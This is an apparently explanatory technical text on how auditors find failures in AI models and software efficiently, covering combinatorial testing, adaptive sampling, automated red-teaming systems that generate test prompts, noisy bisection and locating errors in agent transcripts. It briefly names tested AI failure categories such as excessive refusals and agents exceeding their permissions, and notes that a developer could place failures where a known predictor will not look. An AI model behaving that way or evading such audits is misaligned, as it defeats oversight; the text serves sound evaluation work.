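*Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022), part of the manual for a mathematics program, gives the general construction. Each of the ten conditions is on in a different set of three tests from tests 2 to 6, which uses all ten possible sets. Any two sets share at least one test, so some test has both conditions on. Because the sets differ, another test has only the first condition on, and another has only the second. Test 1 has both off. Five tests would be enough for only four conditions.

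Trying all the combinations would take 1,024 tests. But if the model fails whenever two particular conditions are on, a quarter of all combinations fail, so 11 random ones have a 95% chance of including a failure. The array is certain to include one and needs about half as many tests.

Finding the responsible pair takes more checks. Suppose the model fails whenever conditions 3 and 7 are both on, and so fails only test 3. That test contains 45 pairs of settings, and the five passing tests rule out 30 of them. If the auditor knows that a single pair is responsible, four more checks can identify it among the remaining 15. If a larger combination might be responsible, the auditor can change each of the ten settings in test 3, one at a time, and see which changes make the model pass.

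The guarantee covers only pairs of conditions. If a failure needs three particular conditions to be on, the six tests miss it for 30 of the 120 possible sets of three. If it needs four, they miss it for 135 of the 210 possible sets.

The guarantee also depends on how the auditor divides the input into conditions. *M³-Test* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about images, points out that if the image version and the text version are the two conditions, covering every pair means testing every combination. With 32 versions of each, that is 1,024 tests. Describing each version by the type and strength of its alteration allows a smaller array but weakens the guarantee. *M³-Test* therefore also runs every combination and counts the failures that a smaller set misses.

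### How many conditions real failures involve

The evidence comes mainly from conventional software. *Software Fault Complexity and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) found that failures in several fields came from combinations of relatively few conditions. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarises studies that NIST, the US standards institute, carried out between 1999 and 2004. In those studies, one or two conditions caused most failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three, four or more. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that, across thousands of failure reports, no failure needed more than six.

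Testing pairs of conditions can still miss many software faults, as studies have estimated that it would find between 50% and 97% of them. One fault in a medical device appeared only when four conditions were true at once, including that 31 days had passed and that the battery was in a particular state. NIST therefore recommends covering all combinations of four to six conditions when strong assurance matters.

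These findings may not carry over to language models. A conventional program often fails because the values of a few variables lead it to run faulty code. A language model's answer can depend on every word of the prompt, and there is no guarantee that only a few of them matter. *TestifAI* (2026) describes how researchers have used covering arrays to test deep learning systems, and states that the method assumes most failures involve few conditions. An auditor can test this assumption on a small scale by running every combination of a small set of conditions and counting how many conditions must be combined to produce each failure.

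### When a pooled result misleads

A judge may overlook one bad output among many good ones. Pooled blood tests have the same weakness, because healthy samples can dilute an infected one until the test no longer detects it. Dilution was the main reason nobody adopted Dorfman's plan at the time.

Even a small chance that the judge misses a failure adds up over repeated checks. Suppose a judge misses a lone failure in a pool 5% of the time. Binary splitting takes 11 checks to find one failure among 1,024 outputs, and on average about six of the pools checked contain it, so the search goes wrong about 26% of the time. If the judge misses the failure in the first check, the auditor reports that there is none. If the judge misses it later, the search continues in the wrong half and ends at a sound output. The auditor can detect this later kind of miss by checking that output alone. To choose a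 safer pool size before the audit, the auditor can plant known failures among 8, 16 or 32 sound outputs and count how many the judge catches.

Items can also fail only in combination. Two answers may each be harmless, yet together give complete instructions for a crime. A pool containing both fails, but when the auditor splits it, both halves may pass. Binary splitting checks only one half, so an auditor using it would assume the other half fails and end up flagging a harmless answer.

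In other cases, many items can each cause the same failure. If thousands of training examples teach the same fault, a model trained on either half of them will have it. Delta debugging then ends with a small set of examples that is enough to teach the fault. But deleting that set from the full training data would not remove the fault, because the other examples would still teach it.

A search that shortens a failing input can also end up finding a different failure. Zeller crashed a text-formatting program with 1,000 random characters and reduced them to two or three, but these caused a different crash. When he counted only crashes at the original place in the program, more than 50 characters remained, and the number of tests rose from 55 to 3,547. *SEDCoT* (2026), a method for translating old COBOL programs with a language model, avoids some of this risk by showing the model the full failing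 inputs first and shortening them only in the last round of repairs.

Masking can mislead the auditor here too. Zeller studied a C compiler that crashed on a short program. Switching on all 31 of its optimisation options stopped the crash. Delta debugging took seven tests to find one option that prevented the crash and, after Zeller removed that option, another seven to find a second. With the remaining 29 options on, the compiler crashed again.

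## Using predictions of where failures lie

Rankings and pools save checks when the auditor can rely on a rule about how failures are arranged. Often the auditor can only predict that failures are more likely in some places than in others. Asgari and colleagues used such a prediction when they let a language model pick the hardest software repairs. If the auditor can quantify the prediction, they can use a simple rule to order the checks.

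### Where to look first

Suppose users have reported a fault, and the auditor knows that it lies in one of three categories of prompts. Each check runs a random prompt from one category. Only some prompts in the right category trigger the fault, so a check there can miss it. The auditor estimates three numbers for each category: the chance p that the fault lies there, the chance q that one check reveals the fault if it is there, and the cost c of a check. The classical rule from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects, is to check next in the category with the highest p × q ÷ c.

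| Category | p | q | c | p × q ÷ c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal questions | 60% | 10% | $1 | 0.060 |
| Long documents | 30% | 50% | $2 | 0.075 |
| Date arithmetic | 10% | 80% | $1 | 0.080 |

The auditor checks date arithmetic first, although the fault is least likely to be there, because one check uses little of the audit's budget and would probably reveal a fault in that category. If the model passes, the auditor multiplies the category's p by 1 − q, which cuts p from 10% to 2% and the score to 0.016. Strictly, the auditor should then rescale all three probabilities to add up to 100%, but this doesn't change which score is highest.

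The second check goes to long documents. If it passes too, the score for long documents halves to 0.0375, and legal questions have the highest score, 0.060. Each pass on a legal question lowers that category's score by only a tenth, so the next five checks go to legal questions and the eighth goes to long documents. These eight checks cost $10 and have a 55% chance of finding the fault. Spending $10 only on legal questions, the category most likely to contain the fault, gives a 39% chance.

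Comparing the two possible orders of a pair of neighbouring checks shows why the rule works. Suppose checks A and B are in different categories. A finds the fault with probability a and takes effort c, while B finds it with probability b and takes effort d. The auditor runs the later check only if the earlier one doesn't find the fault, so the average effort is c + d − ad if A comes first and c + d − bc if B does. A should therefore come first when a/c is larger than b/d. Any plan that breaks the rule contains a neighbouring pair that the auditor can swap to lower the average effort.

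The result assumes there is one fault, the estimates are right, and every check in a category has the same chance of success. The rule never assigns a check to a category whose p is zero, no matter how many checks elsewhere find nothing, so an auditor should give even unlikely categories a small nonzero p.

### Learning the chances during the audit

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, lets an auditor start without such estimates. It suits an audit that runs the same scenarios repeatedly to collect as many failures as possible. For each scenario, the auditor keeps a probability distribution over its possible failure rates. Before the first run, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After f failures and s passes, the distribution is Beta(f + 1, s + 1), whose mean is (f + 1)/(f + s + 2).

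To choose the next run, the auditor draws a random failure rate from each scenario's distribution, runs the scenario with the highest draw, and updates that scenario's distribution with the result. Suppose one scenario has failed three of four runs, a second has passed all four, and a third is untried. Their average rates are 67%, 17% and 50%. The untried scenario draws a higher rate than the first about a third of the time, so it still gets run sometimes. The second draws a higher rate than the first only about 2% of the time. As results accumulate, the distributions narrow and the auditor explores less.

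*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tested this method on 70 scenarios from τ-bench, a benchmark where agents use tools and talk to simulated users. In each scenario, an agent handles an airline customer's requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o played both the agent and the user in 824 recorded trials, 6 to 17 per scenario. The paper then replayed these trials: each time a selection method chose a scenario, it received one of that scenario's recorded results, in random order and without repeats. The paper ran each method 30 times with different shuffles.

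A failure scored points for its likely consequences:

- 5 points if the task involved an irreversible action
- 4 points if it changed a record and required payment or confirmation
- 3 points if it changed a record without either
- 1 point if it only looked up information

The method multiplied each random draw by the scenario's points before choosing the highest. A second version also used 17 features of each task, such as whether it involved a payment. A statistical model predicted the failure rate from these features, and the method counted the prediction as two extra trials. The table gives each method's score as a share of the ideal, which is the score from choosing trials when all their recorded results are already known.

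| Method | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even allocation | 25% | 26% | 37% | 81% |
| Highest observed failure rate | 66% | 76% | 70% | 99.9% |
| Highest points × observed failure rate | 82% | 81% | 83% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 82% | 78% | 90% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with task features | 86% | 80% | 90% | 99.7% |

With 50 trials, Thompson sampling with task features scored 215 points, compared with 62 for even allocation and 250 for the ideal. Of the 70 scenarios, 24 had no recorded failures. Those 24 scenarios took up 34% of the trials under even allocation and 2.8% under Thompson sampling with task features.

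Much simpler methods also did well. The third method in the table usually runs the scenario with the highest product of points and observed failure rate, but one time in ten it picks a scenario at random. It reached 82% of the ideal with 50 trials. Task features helped at 50 and 100 trials, when most scenarios had few results, but made no clear difference after that. Thompson sampling's main advantage over the simpler method came at 300 and 500 trials. By 700 trials, the methods had used 85% of the recordings, so they had few left to choose from.

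### How many different failures?

The score counts every failing trial, including repeated failures of the same scenario. The ideal score of 250, for example, is 50 failures worth 5 points each, whether they come from a handful of scenarios or from dozens.

The study's cost figures imply that, with 50 trials, even allocation found about 22 failures worth an average of 2.9 points each, while Thompson sampling with task features found about 44 worth an average of 4.9. Thompson sampling's 3.5-fold advantage therefore comes from both finding about twice as many failures and favoring tasks that score more points.

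The 22 failures from even allocation all came from different scenarios, because each of the 50 trials used a different one of the 70. The 44 failures may have come from far fewer scenarios. A developer who wants a list of different faults to fix might learn more from the 22. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more varied ones.

An auditor who wants to find different failures can stop checking a scenario after its first failure. On these recordings, no method could then count more than 46 failures, one for each scenario that ever failed. Repeated runs are still useful for learning whether a serious failure happens once or nearly every time.

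Failures were also common in this collection, occurring in more than two in five of the evenly allocated trials, so Thompson sampling had failures to learn from almost immediately. If only 1% of trials failed, 50 random trials would contain no failure about 60% of the time. In those cases, the method would have data on which scenarios passed but no example of a failure.

### Writing new tests

Instead of choosing from a fixed list, an auditor can choose a kind of test and have a language model write new examples of it. Many such systems decide where to aim with an upper confidence bound, or UCB, which adds a bonus for lack of evidence to the observed failure rate. After N tests in total, k of them in one category, the category's score is

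failure rate + w√(ln N/k),

where w sets the size of the bonus. Suppose w is 1 and the auditor has run 100 tests. A category with 8 failures in 40 tests scores 0.20 + 0.34 = 0.54. A category with no failures in 5 tests scores 0 + 0.96 = 0.96, so it gets the next test. Unlike Thompson sampling, UCB involves no random draw.

*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) looked for false or incomplete answers from assistants that answer questions about meetings. A language model, the planner, receives earlier results and the UCB scores, then chooses which kinds of reasoning to test, such as recalling who said something or putting events in order. A second model writes the questions, and a third marks the answers without access to the planner's reasons. Each run asks up to 200 questions in batches of ten.

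*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) arranges questions in a search tree, where each new question builds on an earlier one. The system first decides whether to explore a new topic or vary an existing question. It then uses an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule to find which questions most often lead to new ones that the tested model gets wrong. The model that writes the questions can search the web and run code to verify the correct answers.

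In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) used Thompson sampling to choose among 12 categories of risk, including made-up facts, excessive refusals and agents that exceed their permissions. One model writes the tests, another takes them and a third judges the results. In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 covered each category once and found no failures. The first failure came at test 13, and 58 of the 87 tests from then on went to the two weakest categories.

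| Study | Failures found | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Khairy and colleagues | 7.1% of questions | 2.9% when the system chose the kind of reasoning at random |
| Huang and colleagues | 71% to 90% of questions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target | 35% to 67% for two earlier methods |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8.1% to 77% of tests, with Kimi K2.6 as the target | 0% to 5.5% when replaying benchmark prompts unchanged |

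The percentages in different rows aren't comparable, because the targets, tasks and definitions of failure differ. They also aren't estimates of how often the models fail in ordinary use, since they cover only what each search found.

Only the first comparison isolates the effect of choosing where to look. In 200 questions, 7.1% is about 14 failures and 2.9% is about 6. Both versions found equally few failures in the first batch, but by the fifteenth the full system had found 3.5 times as many, which suggests that it was learning from its results. Without the UCB scores, the system still found failures in 6.2% of questions, which is close enough to 7.1% that the difference could be chance, so most of the gain came from the planner's use of earlier results.

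Zhang and colleagues' system both chose where to test and rewrote the benchmark prompts, while the comparison did neither. The rewriting clearly mattered. They tried every combination of seven models as the writer, which rewrote the prompts, and seven as the judge, with the same selection rule throughout. Averaged across the judges, the system found failures in 58% of tests with GPT-5.5 as the writer and in 13% to 26% with the other six writers. The choice of writer accounted for about 74% of the variation among the 49 runs and the choice of judge for about 6%, although each combination was run only once.

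Huang and colleagues come closest to measuring whether the failures differ from one another. They had a language model describe how each answer went wrong, then grouped failures with similar questions and errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, failures from existing benchmarks formed 4 groups averaging 60 failures each, while those from the new system formed 19 groups averaging 13. The groups contained almost the same number of failures in total, 241 and 239, so the extra groups do not simply reflect a larger sample. But 37% of the system's failures on this model belonged to no group, and the number of groups depends on how finely the method divides the failures.

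Failures of one model can help predict those of another. Khairy and colleagues gave GPT-5.2-chat, the strongest model they searched, questions that two weaker OpenAI models had failed. It failed 17% to 20% of them, compared with 5.2% of the questions in a new search for its own failures. An auditor could therefore begin with the known failures of earlier models and then search for new weaknesses.

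### Testing the predictions of a learned model

Some systems are regular enough for an auditor to build a working model of them during the audit and use it to predict failures. Black-box checking does this for software that moves between a limited number of internal states, such as a server that behaves differently before and after a user logs in. Each query sends the system a sequence of inputs and records its outputs:

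1. A learning program uses the results so far to draw a diagram of the system's states and how inputs move it between them.
2. A second program searches the diagram for any sequence of inputs that would break a requirement, for example by opening a connection before login.
3. If it finds one, the auditor tries that sequence on the real system. If the system breaks the requirement, the auditor has located a failure. Otherwise the diagram was wrong, and the learning program corrects it.
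4. If the diagram predicts no violation, the auditor tests whether it matches the system in other ways and corrects any errors.

Most users of this approach search for violations only once the diagram seems complete. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, measured how many queries they could avoid by searching every unfinished diagram as well. They used 77 models of real network software and industrial controllers, with 310 known violations. They could compare the two methods directly on the 118 violations for which the learning program could also complete the diagram. On these, searching the unfinished diagrams took an average of 3% of the queries needed when searching only the complete one.

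A crude diagram of a system is often enough to reveal a violation. On average, the learned diagrams had 17 states when they revealed one, while the systems had 210. One controller had 3,966 states, yet diagrams with about 14 states revealed violations of 5 of its 17 requirements. The method can therefore find failures in systems too large to learn in full.

The saving almost disappears when the auditor wants to confirm that a requirement holds, because a violation can turn up early but ruling one out requires learning the rest of the diagram. Among the fully learned systems that met at least one requirement, running the method to the end took 92% of the queries needed to learn the complete diagram.

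Pellen and colleagues also compared the method with ordinary testing based on the requirements alone, using 48 violations that black-box checking had found fairly easily. Ordinary testing found 32 of them, even with ten times as many tests.

All 77 systems were deterministic, so the same inputs always gave the same outputs. The researchers also ran them as simulations and knew when a diagram was complete. With a real system, further testing might always reveal another state. A language model is much harder to diagram, since its answer can change when the auditor repeats the same input.

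### Asking for explanations

An explanation can give an auditor more information than a pass or fail. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) calculated how many queries explanations save when an auditor checks whether a feature can change a model's decision, such as whether an applicant's age can affect a loan decision. The auditor cannot see inside the model, but the company that holds it returns a decision and an explanation for each query.

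Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of applicants who differ only in age. If age changes the decision for 1% of such pairs, the auditor needs to test 299 pairs to have a 95% chance of finding one, as with any 1% failure rate.

One query is enough to audit a linear classifier if the answer comes with a counterfactual explanation, meaning the nearest input that would get the other decision. A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose the model approves a loan when 2 × income − debt is above 3, and ignores age. An applicant with income 4, debt 1 and age 30 has a total of 7. The nearest point where the decision changes has income 2.4, debt 1.8 and age 30. The shortest route to the other decision changes every feature in proportion to its weight, so a feature that stays the same has a weight of zero. The auditor learns that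 age plays no part without discovering the exact weights.

Other explanations help less in the worst case. An anchor describes a region around the input where the decision stays the same. A truthful company could always describe a region that extends away from the threshold, giving the auditor no more information than the decision itself. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of branching questions, and the explanation is the path taken. The auditor may have to see almost every path, so the number of queries can grow in proportion to the size of the tree. In experiments on standard datasets, Yadav and colleagues found that both kinds of audit usually took far fewer queries than the worst case.

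These counts, including the one-query result, assume that the company answers truthfully and that the auditor knows which type of model it uses. If the boundary between approvals and refusals is curved, the effect of age can be visible at one point but not at another, and a false explanation can hide it everywhere. A language model's written account of its own answer is not a counterfactual in this sense, because it may not describe the nearest change that would alter the answer.

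### Why the lower bounds still hold

These results are consistent with the earlier proof that adaptive search cannot help when failures lie at random positions, as in Srivastava's construction. Each reduction in checks depends on a regularity in how the system fails. In the airline trials, some scenarios failed repeatedly and others never did. The network software had few enough states for a small diagram to predict its behaviour, and the loan model was linear.

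Suppose exactly one item in the list of 1,024 fails, and a predictor marks 128 items as suspicious, with an 80% chance that the failure is among them. The auditor checks the marked items in random order, then the rest. On average, the auditor finds the failure after 167 checks, compared with 512.5 without the prediction. Reaching a 95% chance of finding it takes 800 checks instead of 973, a much smaller reduction, because the auditor must also find the failure in most of the cases where the predictor misses it. Being certain of locating the failure still takes 1,023 checks.

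If the predictor picks its 128 items at random, the average number of checks returns to 512.5. The average rises to 576.5 if the failure always lies outside the marked group, which a developer who knows how the predictor works could arrange.

An auditor can use predictions without depending on them entirely by making some checks at random and the rest where failures are predicted. The random checks work equally well wherever the failures lie.

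### The rising cost of new failures

Even a successful search tends to slow down, because it finds the easiest failures first. The best evidence comes from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing programs often adapt, for example by keeping inputs that reach new parts of the code and altering them.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs. But a steady increase in the number of new bugs found in the same time required exponentially more computing, even without any loss from coordinating the machines. Each additional bug could require twice as many machines.

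A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a language model has many kinds of failure. A random check has a 1 in 10 chance of revealing the first kind, 1 in 20 the second, 1 in 40 the third, and so on. On average, an auditor finds about 4.7 kinds in 100 checks, 5.7 in 200, and 6.7 in 400. Finding one more kind therefore requires about twice as many checks in total. At $1.43 a check, the first 100 checks cost $143, but finding three more kinds takes about 800 checks in total, which cost $1,144.

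The exact doubling comes from assuming that each kind of failure is half as common as the one before. If all kinds were equally common, the auditor would find most of them at about the same time. In real audits, some kinds are usually much rarer than others, so the number found early is a poor guide to how many more the auditor will find in the next batch of checks.

A good prediction can make a rare failure common among the items checked. In this model, the eighth kind of failure appears once in 1,280 random checks. Suppose it affects contracts written in Polish, and one in ten of them triggers it. An auditor who tests Polish contracts then finds it after ten checks on average. The number of checks needed rises again when the auditor runs out of such ideas.

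## Checks that give wrong or varying answers

Bisection finds the first faulty version among 1,024 in ten checks if every check gives the right answer. If each check is right 90% of the time, all ten are right only about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). After one wrong answer, plain bisection continues in the wrong half of the list and never returns to the correct half.

An auditor can get a misleading answer for three reasons:

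- The model varies. The same prompt passes on one run and fails on the next.
- The judge errs at random. It passes an output once and fails the same output when asked again.
- The test or the judge is wrong in the same way every time. For example, a test may accept only one of several correct answers.

Repeating a check helps if the model's answers vary or the judge errs at random. If the same error recurs every time, repetition doesn't correct it and makes the auditor more confident in the wrong result.

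To find out whether varying results come from the judge or the model, the auditor can save one output and have the judge mark it several times. If the verdicts differ, the judge is unreliable. If they agree, the auditor can run the model again and have the judge mark the new outputs, and any differences then probably come from the model. A result that never changes may still be wrong, which only a different judge or a person can detect.

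### Failures that appear only sometimes

Suppose an item fails in 10% of runs. The chance of seeing at least one failure in m runs is 1 − 0.9^m, which first reaches 95% at 29 runs. The five attempts that Terminal-Bench allows for each task would reveal the failure 41% of the time, and METR's six would reveal it 47% of the time. Estimating the failure rate to within about five percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 138 runs.

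Running all 1,024 items 29 times takes 29,696 runs, which would cost about $42,500 at $1.43 each. The auditor needs far fewer runs if several items share the weakness. If ten items each fail in 10% of runs, the auditor needs a total of 29 runs on those ten items. Running the whole list three times includes 30 such runs and has a 96% chance of finding at least one failure, for about $4,400. Spreading the runs evenly works best when nothing distinguishes the items, because each run that an item passes makes it slightly less likely to be one of the ten.

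Random errors by the judge can also make sound outputs look like failures. Suppose ten of the 1,024 items really fail on every run, and the judge catches all ten but also fails 1% of sound outputs. It will then flag about 20 outputs, half of them sound. Marking those 20 a second time, and keeping only the ones that fail again, leaves 0.1 false alarms on average. This adds about 20 checks, compared with 1,024 for marking the whole list again.

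### Repeating each step of a bisection

The simplest way to protect a bisection from wrong answers is to repeat every check and take the majority answer. The table assumes that each check is right 90% of the time and that errors are independent.

| Checks at each step | Total checks | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 35% |
| 3 | 30 | 75% |
| 5 | 50 | 92% |
| 7 | 70 | 97% |

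The auditor doesn't always need all seven checks, because four matching answers already settle the majority. Stopping there lowers the average total from 70 checks to about 44 without changing the accuracy.

*Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) describes a better stopping rule. The auditor starts with even odds on pass and fail, updates them after every answer, and stops when either result is likely enough. If answers are 90% accurate, each one multiplies the odds of the result it supports by nine, so a lead of three answers gives odds of 729 to 1. Reaching that lead takes 3.7 checks on average. A whole search takes about 37 checks and is right 98.6% of the time.

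Repeating a check helps much less when the errors are not independent. Suppose the judge is still wrong 10% of the time, but for 2% of versions it gives the same wrong answer however often the auditor asks. With seven checks at each step, the auditor then gets all ten steps right only 81% of the time, instead of 97%, and more repeats cannot raise that above 82%.

### Updating instead of repeating

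Repeating each step until it is nearly certain wastes checks, because the early steps don't have to be certain if later results can correct them. Information theory gives a target for a search that uses every answer. If a check is wrong with probability p, it supplies at most

I(p) = 1 + p log2 p + (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

bits of information. A perfect check supplies one bit, and a check that is right 90% of the time supplies 0.53. Identifying one version among 1,024 takes ten bits, so the search needs about 10/0.53, or 19 checks. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) compares the search to sending a message over a faulty line, with the item's position as the message and each check as one use of the line. The target rises steeply as checks get worse, to 53 checks at 75% accuracy and 344 at 60%. At 50%, a check is a coin toss and no number of them will do.

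Burnashev and Zigangirov published a procedure that comes close to this target in 1974. In outline, it works like this:

1. Give every version the same probability of being the first failing one.
2. Check the version that splits the total probability most nearly in half.
3. If it fails, multiply the probability of that version and every earlier one by 0.9, and of every later one by 0.1. If it passes, swap the two multipliers. Then rescale the probabilities to add up to 100%.
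4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one version has a probability of at least 95%, and report that version.

If the checks were perfect, the multipliers would be 1 and 0, and the procedure would be ordinary bisection. Because the checks can be wrong, no version's weight drops to zero, so the search can recover from a mistake. In the table, the first failing version is again 700, and the third check wrongly reports a sound version as failing.

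| Check | Version | Result | Probability that the first failure comes after version 613 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | pass | 72% |
| 2 | 740 | fail | 50% |
| 3 | 613 | fail (wrong) | 10% |
| 4 | 543 | pass | 18% |
| 5 | 582 | pass | 33% |
| 6 | 604 | pass | 59% |

After the wrong answer, the search moves to earlier versions. These keep passing, which would be unlikely if the fault had appeared before version 613, so the probability shifts back toward later versions. The seventh check tests version 638, which puts the search back on the correct side, but the mistake has added a few checks.

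Usually no version splits the probability exactly in half, so Burnashev and Zigangirov chose at random between the two versions closest to the halfway point. Their paper was in Russian, and computer scientists overlooked it for decades. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański argue in *Noisy (Binary) Searching* that the proof of a similar result from 2008 had two gaps. One was that it treated the answers as independent after sorting them by position, although each position depended on earlier answers.

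The 19 checks are only the leading term, and being sure of the answer takes more. Dereniowski and colleagues prove that when every position is equally likely, a search with error probability δ needs at most

(log2 n + log2(1/δ) + 3)/I(p)

checks on average. For 1,024 versions, 90% accurate checks and a 5% chance of error, that is about 33. A lower bound from Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, shows that no method can average fewer than 16. The main terms of Gu and Xu's own formula come to about 21, but that formula is exact only in the limit of very long lists.

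For a list of this size, an auditor may not gain much by updating. To be right 98.6% of the time, the updating procedure is guaranteed to need at most 36 checks on average, compared with 37 for the rule that waits for a lead of three. Its advantage grows with the length of the list. Updating also makes it easier to include other evidence, because the auditor can assign higher starting probabilities to more suspicious versions.

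### Failure rates that rise gradually

So far every check has been equally accurate, wherever it falls in the list. But often the failure rate rises gradually along the list. For example, an auditor might rank 1,024 prompts by length and want to know where the failure rate passes 50%. Very short prompts almost always pass and very long ones almost always fail, but two neighbouring prompts near the crossing might fail in 49.9% and 50.1% of runs. Telling those two apart would take an impractical number of checks.

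*Noisy binary search and its applications* (Karp and Kleinberg, 2007) models this as a row of n coins, each more likely to land heads than the one before. The searcher can toss any coin and wants to find where the chance of heads crosses a target. Getting within a margin ε of the target is enough. The number of tosses grows in proportion to log n/ε², so halving the margin quadruples the number of tosses. For 1,024 prompts and a target of 50%, the leading term is 344 runs for a margin of ten percentage points and 1,384 for a margin of five.

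Karp and Kleinberg gave two algorithms for which the number of checks grows at this rate. For repeated bisection, the number has an extra factor that grows with the length of the list, but so slowly that it hardly matters. Gretta and Price estimate that the better of the two algorithms would need fewer checks than repeated bisection only on lists of more than 10^(10^11) items.

The algorithm that updates probabilities loses so much because it adjusts them cautiously, by less than a third of what each result would justify if every coin were exactly ε from the target. But when many coins are close to the target, full updates can leave the search moving among them, with no single position gaining enough probability to be selected. Gretta and Price noticed that a search in this state spends much of its time on acceptable answers. Their method therefore makes full updates, keeps a list of the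 positions it visits, and takes a regular sample from it for further testing. In their experiments with a ten-point margin, this method used fewer tosses than repeated bisection on lists of 1,000 items or more, and 2.3 times fewer on a billion items.

### Flaky software tests

Software developers have the same problem with flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. *bayesian bisection* (2024) describes a search for the change that introduced an intermittent fault. Ten steps would have taken about four days, and one unlucky run could have missed the fault and made the result wrong. If the last version believed good turned out to be bad, every other version that had passed would be in doubt too.

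A version with an intermittent fault can pass a check many times before it fails. Suppose the fault shows up in 10% of runs. To keep the total chance of error in a ten-step search below 5%, the auditor has to see 51 passes in a row before accepting a version as sound. If the first faulty version is 700, bisection tests seven sound versions and three faulty ones. The sound ones take 51 runs each and the faulty ones about ten each, so the search takes about 387 runs instead of ten.

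Sometimes passes and failures are both doubtful. *Git Bayesect* (2026) presents a tool for cases such as an evaluation that a machine-learning system used to pass 95% of the time and now passes 75%. It updates probabilities as above, and also works when the developer doesn't know the two pass rates in advance. If the rates are known, Gretta and Price's formula gives a leading term of about 162 runs for 1,024 versions.

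Google has studied flaky tests on a large scale. It can't run every test on every change to its code, so when a test fails, any change since its last pass may be to blame. In *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*, Henderson, Dorward and colleagues (2023) assume that a test can fail by accident but never passes by accident. Their method also allows for the first failure being an accident, with no change to blame.

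Suppose one of four suspect changes broke the test, or none did, and each of these five possibilities has a probability of 20%. Suppose also that the test fails by accident in 25% of runs. If the test passes at the second change, neither of the first two changes caused the failure. If it fails there, the probability rises to 36% for each of the first two changes and falls to 9% for each of the other three possibilities. The method then runs the test at the change where the running total of probabilities first reaches 50%, or at the one just before it.

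Google assigns higher starting probabilities to changes in files that the test depends on closely, and uses past records to estimate how likely the failure is to be an accident. For a very flaky test, the search therefore often begins by rerunning the test at the version that failed, and it ends if the test passes there even once.

Henderson and colleagues compared the method with bisection on 13,600 test failures, about 40% of which had no culprit. When there was one, plain bisection found it 96.1% of the time and the full version of the new method found it 97.5% of the time. The gain was larger for failures with no culprit, where the new method was far more accurate than bisection without repeats and needed slightly less testing. Repeating each step of the bisection steadily increased the amount of testing, while accuracy levelled off.

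The correct answers in this comparison came from Google's existing system, which already used the new method, so the comparison may have favoured that method. Google did confirm the answers with many reruns. The test had to pass just before the supposed culprit and fail every time from then on, with at least eight runs for each check, and the result had to still hold 17 hours later.

It makes sense for an auditor to rerun the failing version of a model a few times before searching 1,024 versions for the origin of the failure.

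### Finding the error in an agent's transcript

When an agent fails a long task, a developer wants to know which step went wrong. Because a transcript's steps are in order, bisecting it seems a natural way to find out. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* using Who&When, a collection of 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

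Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the errors, or about 27 minutes for each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels at first and settled these by discussion.

The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the errors in three ways. In the whole-log method, it received the full transcript and picked one step as the error. In the step-by-step method, it received the transcript one step at a time and stopped at the first step it labeled a mistake. In binary search, it picked one half of the transcript as containing the error, received that half, and repeated the process until one step was left. The table shows how often each method picked the right step, with and without access to the correct answer to the agents' task. The short transcripts have at most ten steps, and the long ones have 5 to 130.

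| Method | Short, answer given | Short, no answer | Long, answer given | Long, no answer | Tokens, long transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% | none |
| Whole log | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% | 17,106 |
| Binary search | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 34,659 |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% | 87,720 |

Binary search found the right step in 7% to 24% of cases, which is close to guessing. It also took more reading than a single pass through the transcript. The model reads the whole transcript, then half of it, then a quarter, and so on, which adds up to about twice the transcript's length, as the token counts confirm. The step-by-step method required reading about five times the length, because each question repeated earlier steps. Counting only the questions would understate the computation binary search needs, because that depends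 on how much text the model has to process.

If the auditor needs only a rough location, reading the whole log works better. On the long transcripts, it came within five steps of the error 43% of the time, compared with 36% for binary search and 34% for step-by-step checking. It was also the best way to identify which agent made the error, succeeding in more than half of cases.

### Why halving a transcript does not work

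Long transcripts average 29 steps, so binary search needs about five answers. Getting all five right 7% of the time corresponds to about 59% accuracy per answer, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If the errors were independent, an auditor could in theory make up for this by asking about 200 questions. But if the model misreads the transcript in the same way each time, asking again won't help.

The problem with asking a judge which half of a transcript holds the error is that the judge has to work out where the error is, which is the task the search was supposed to make easier. An auditor who bisects saved versions of a model can instead run a version at each check and observe whether the fault is there.

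Both halves can also contain mistakes. An early error often leads to later ones, and some mistakes do no harm because the agents recover. To find the decisive mistake, the judge must work out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. After its first answer, the judge also no longer sees half of the evidence, including later steps that might have exposed an early error.

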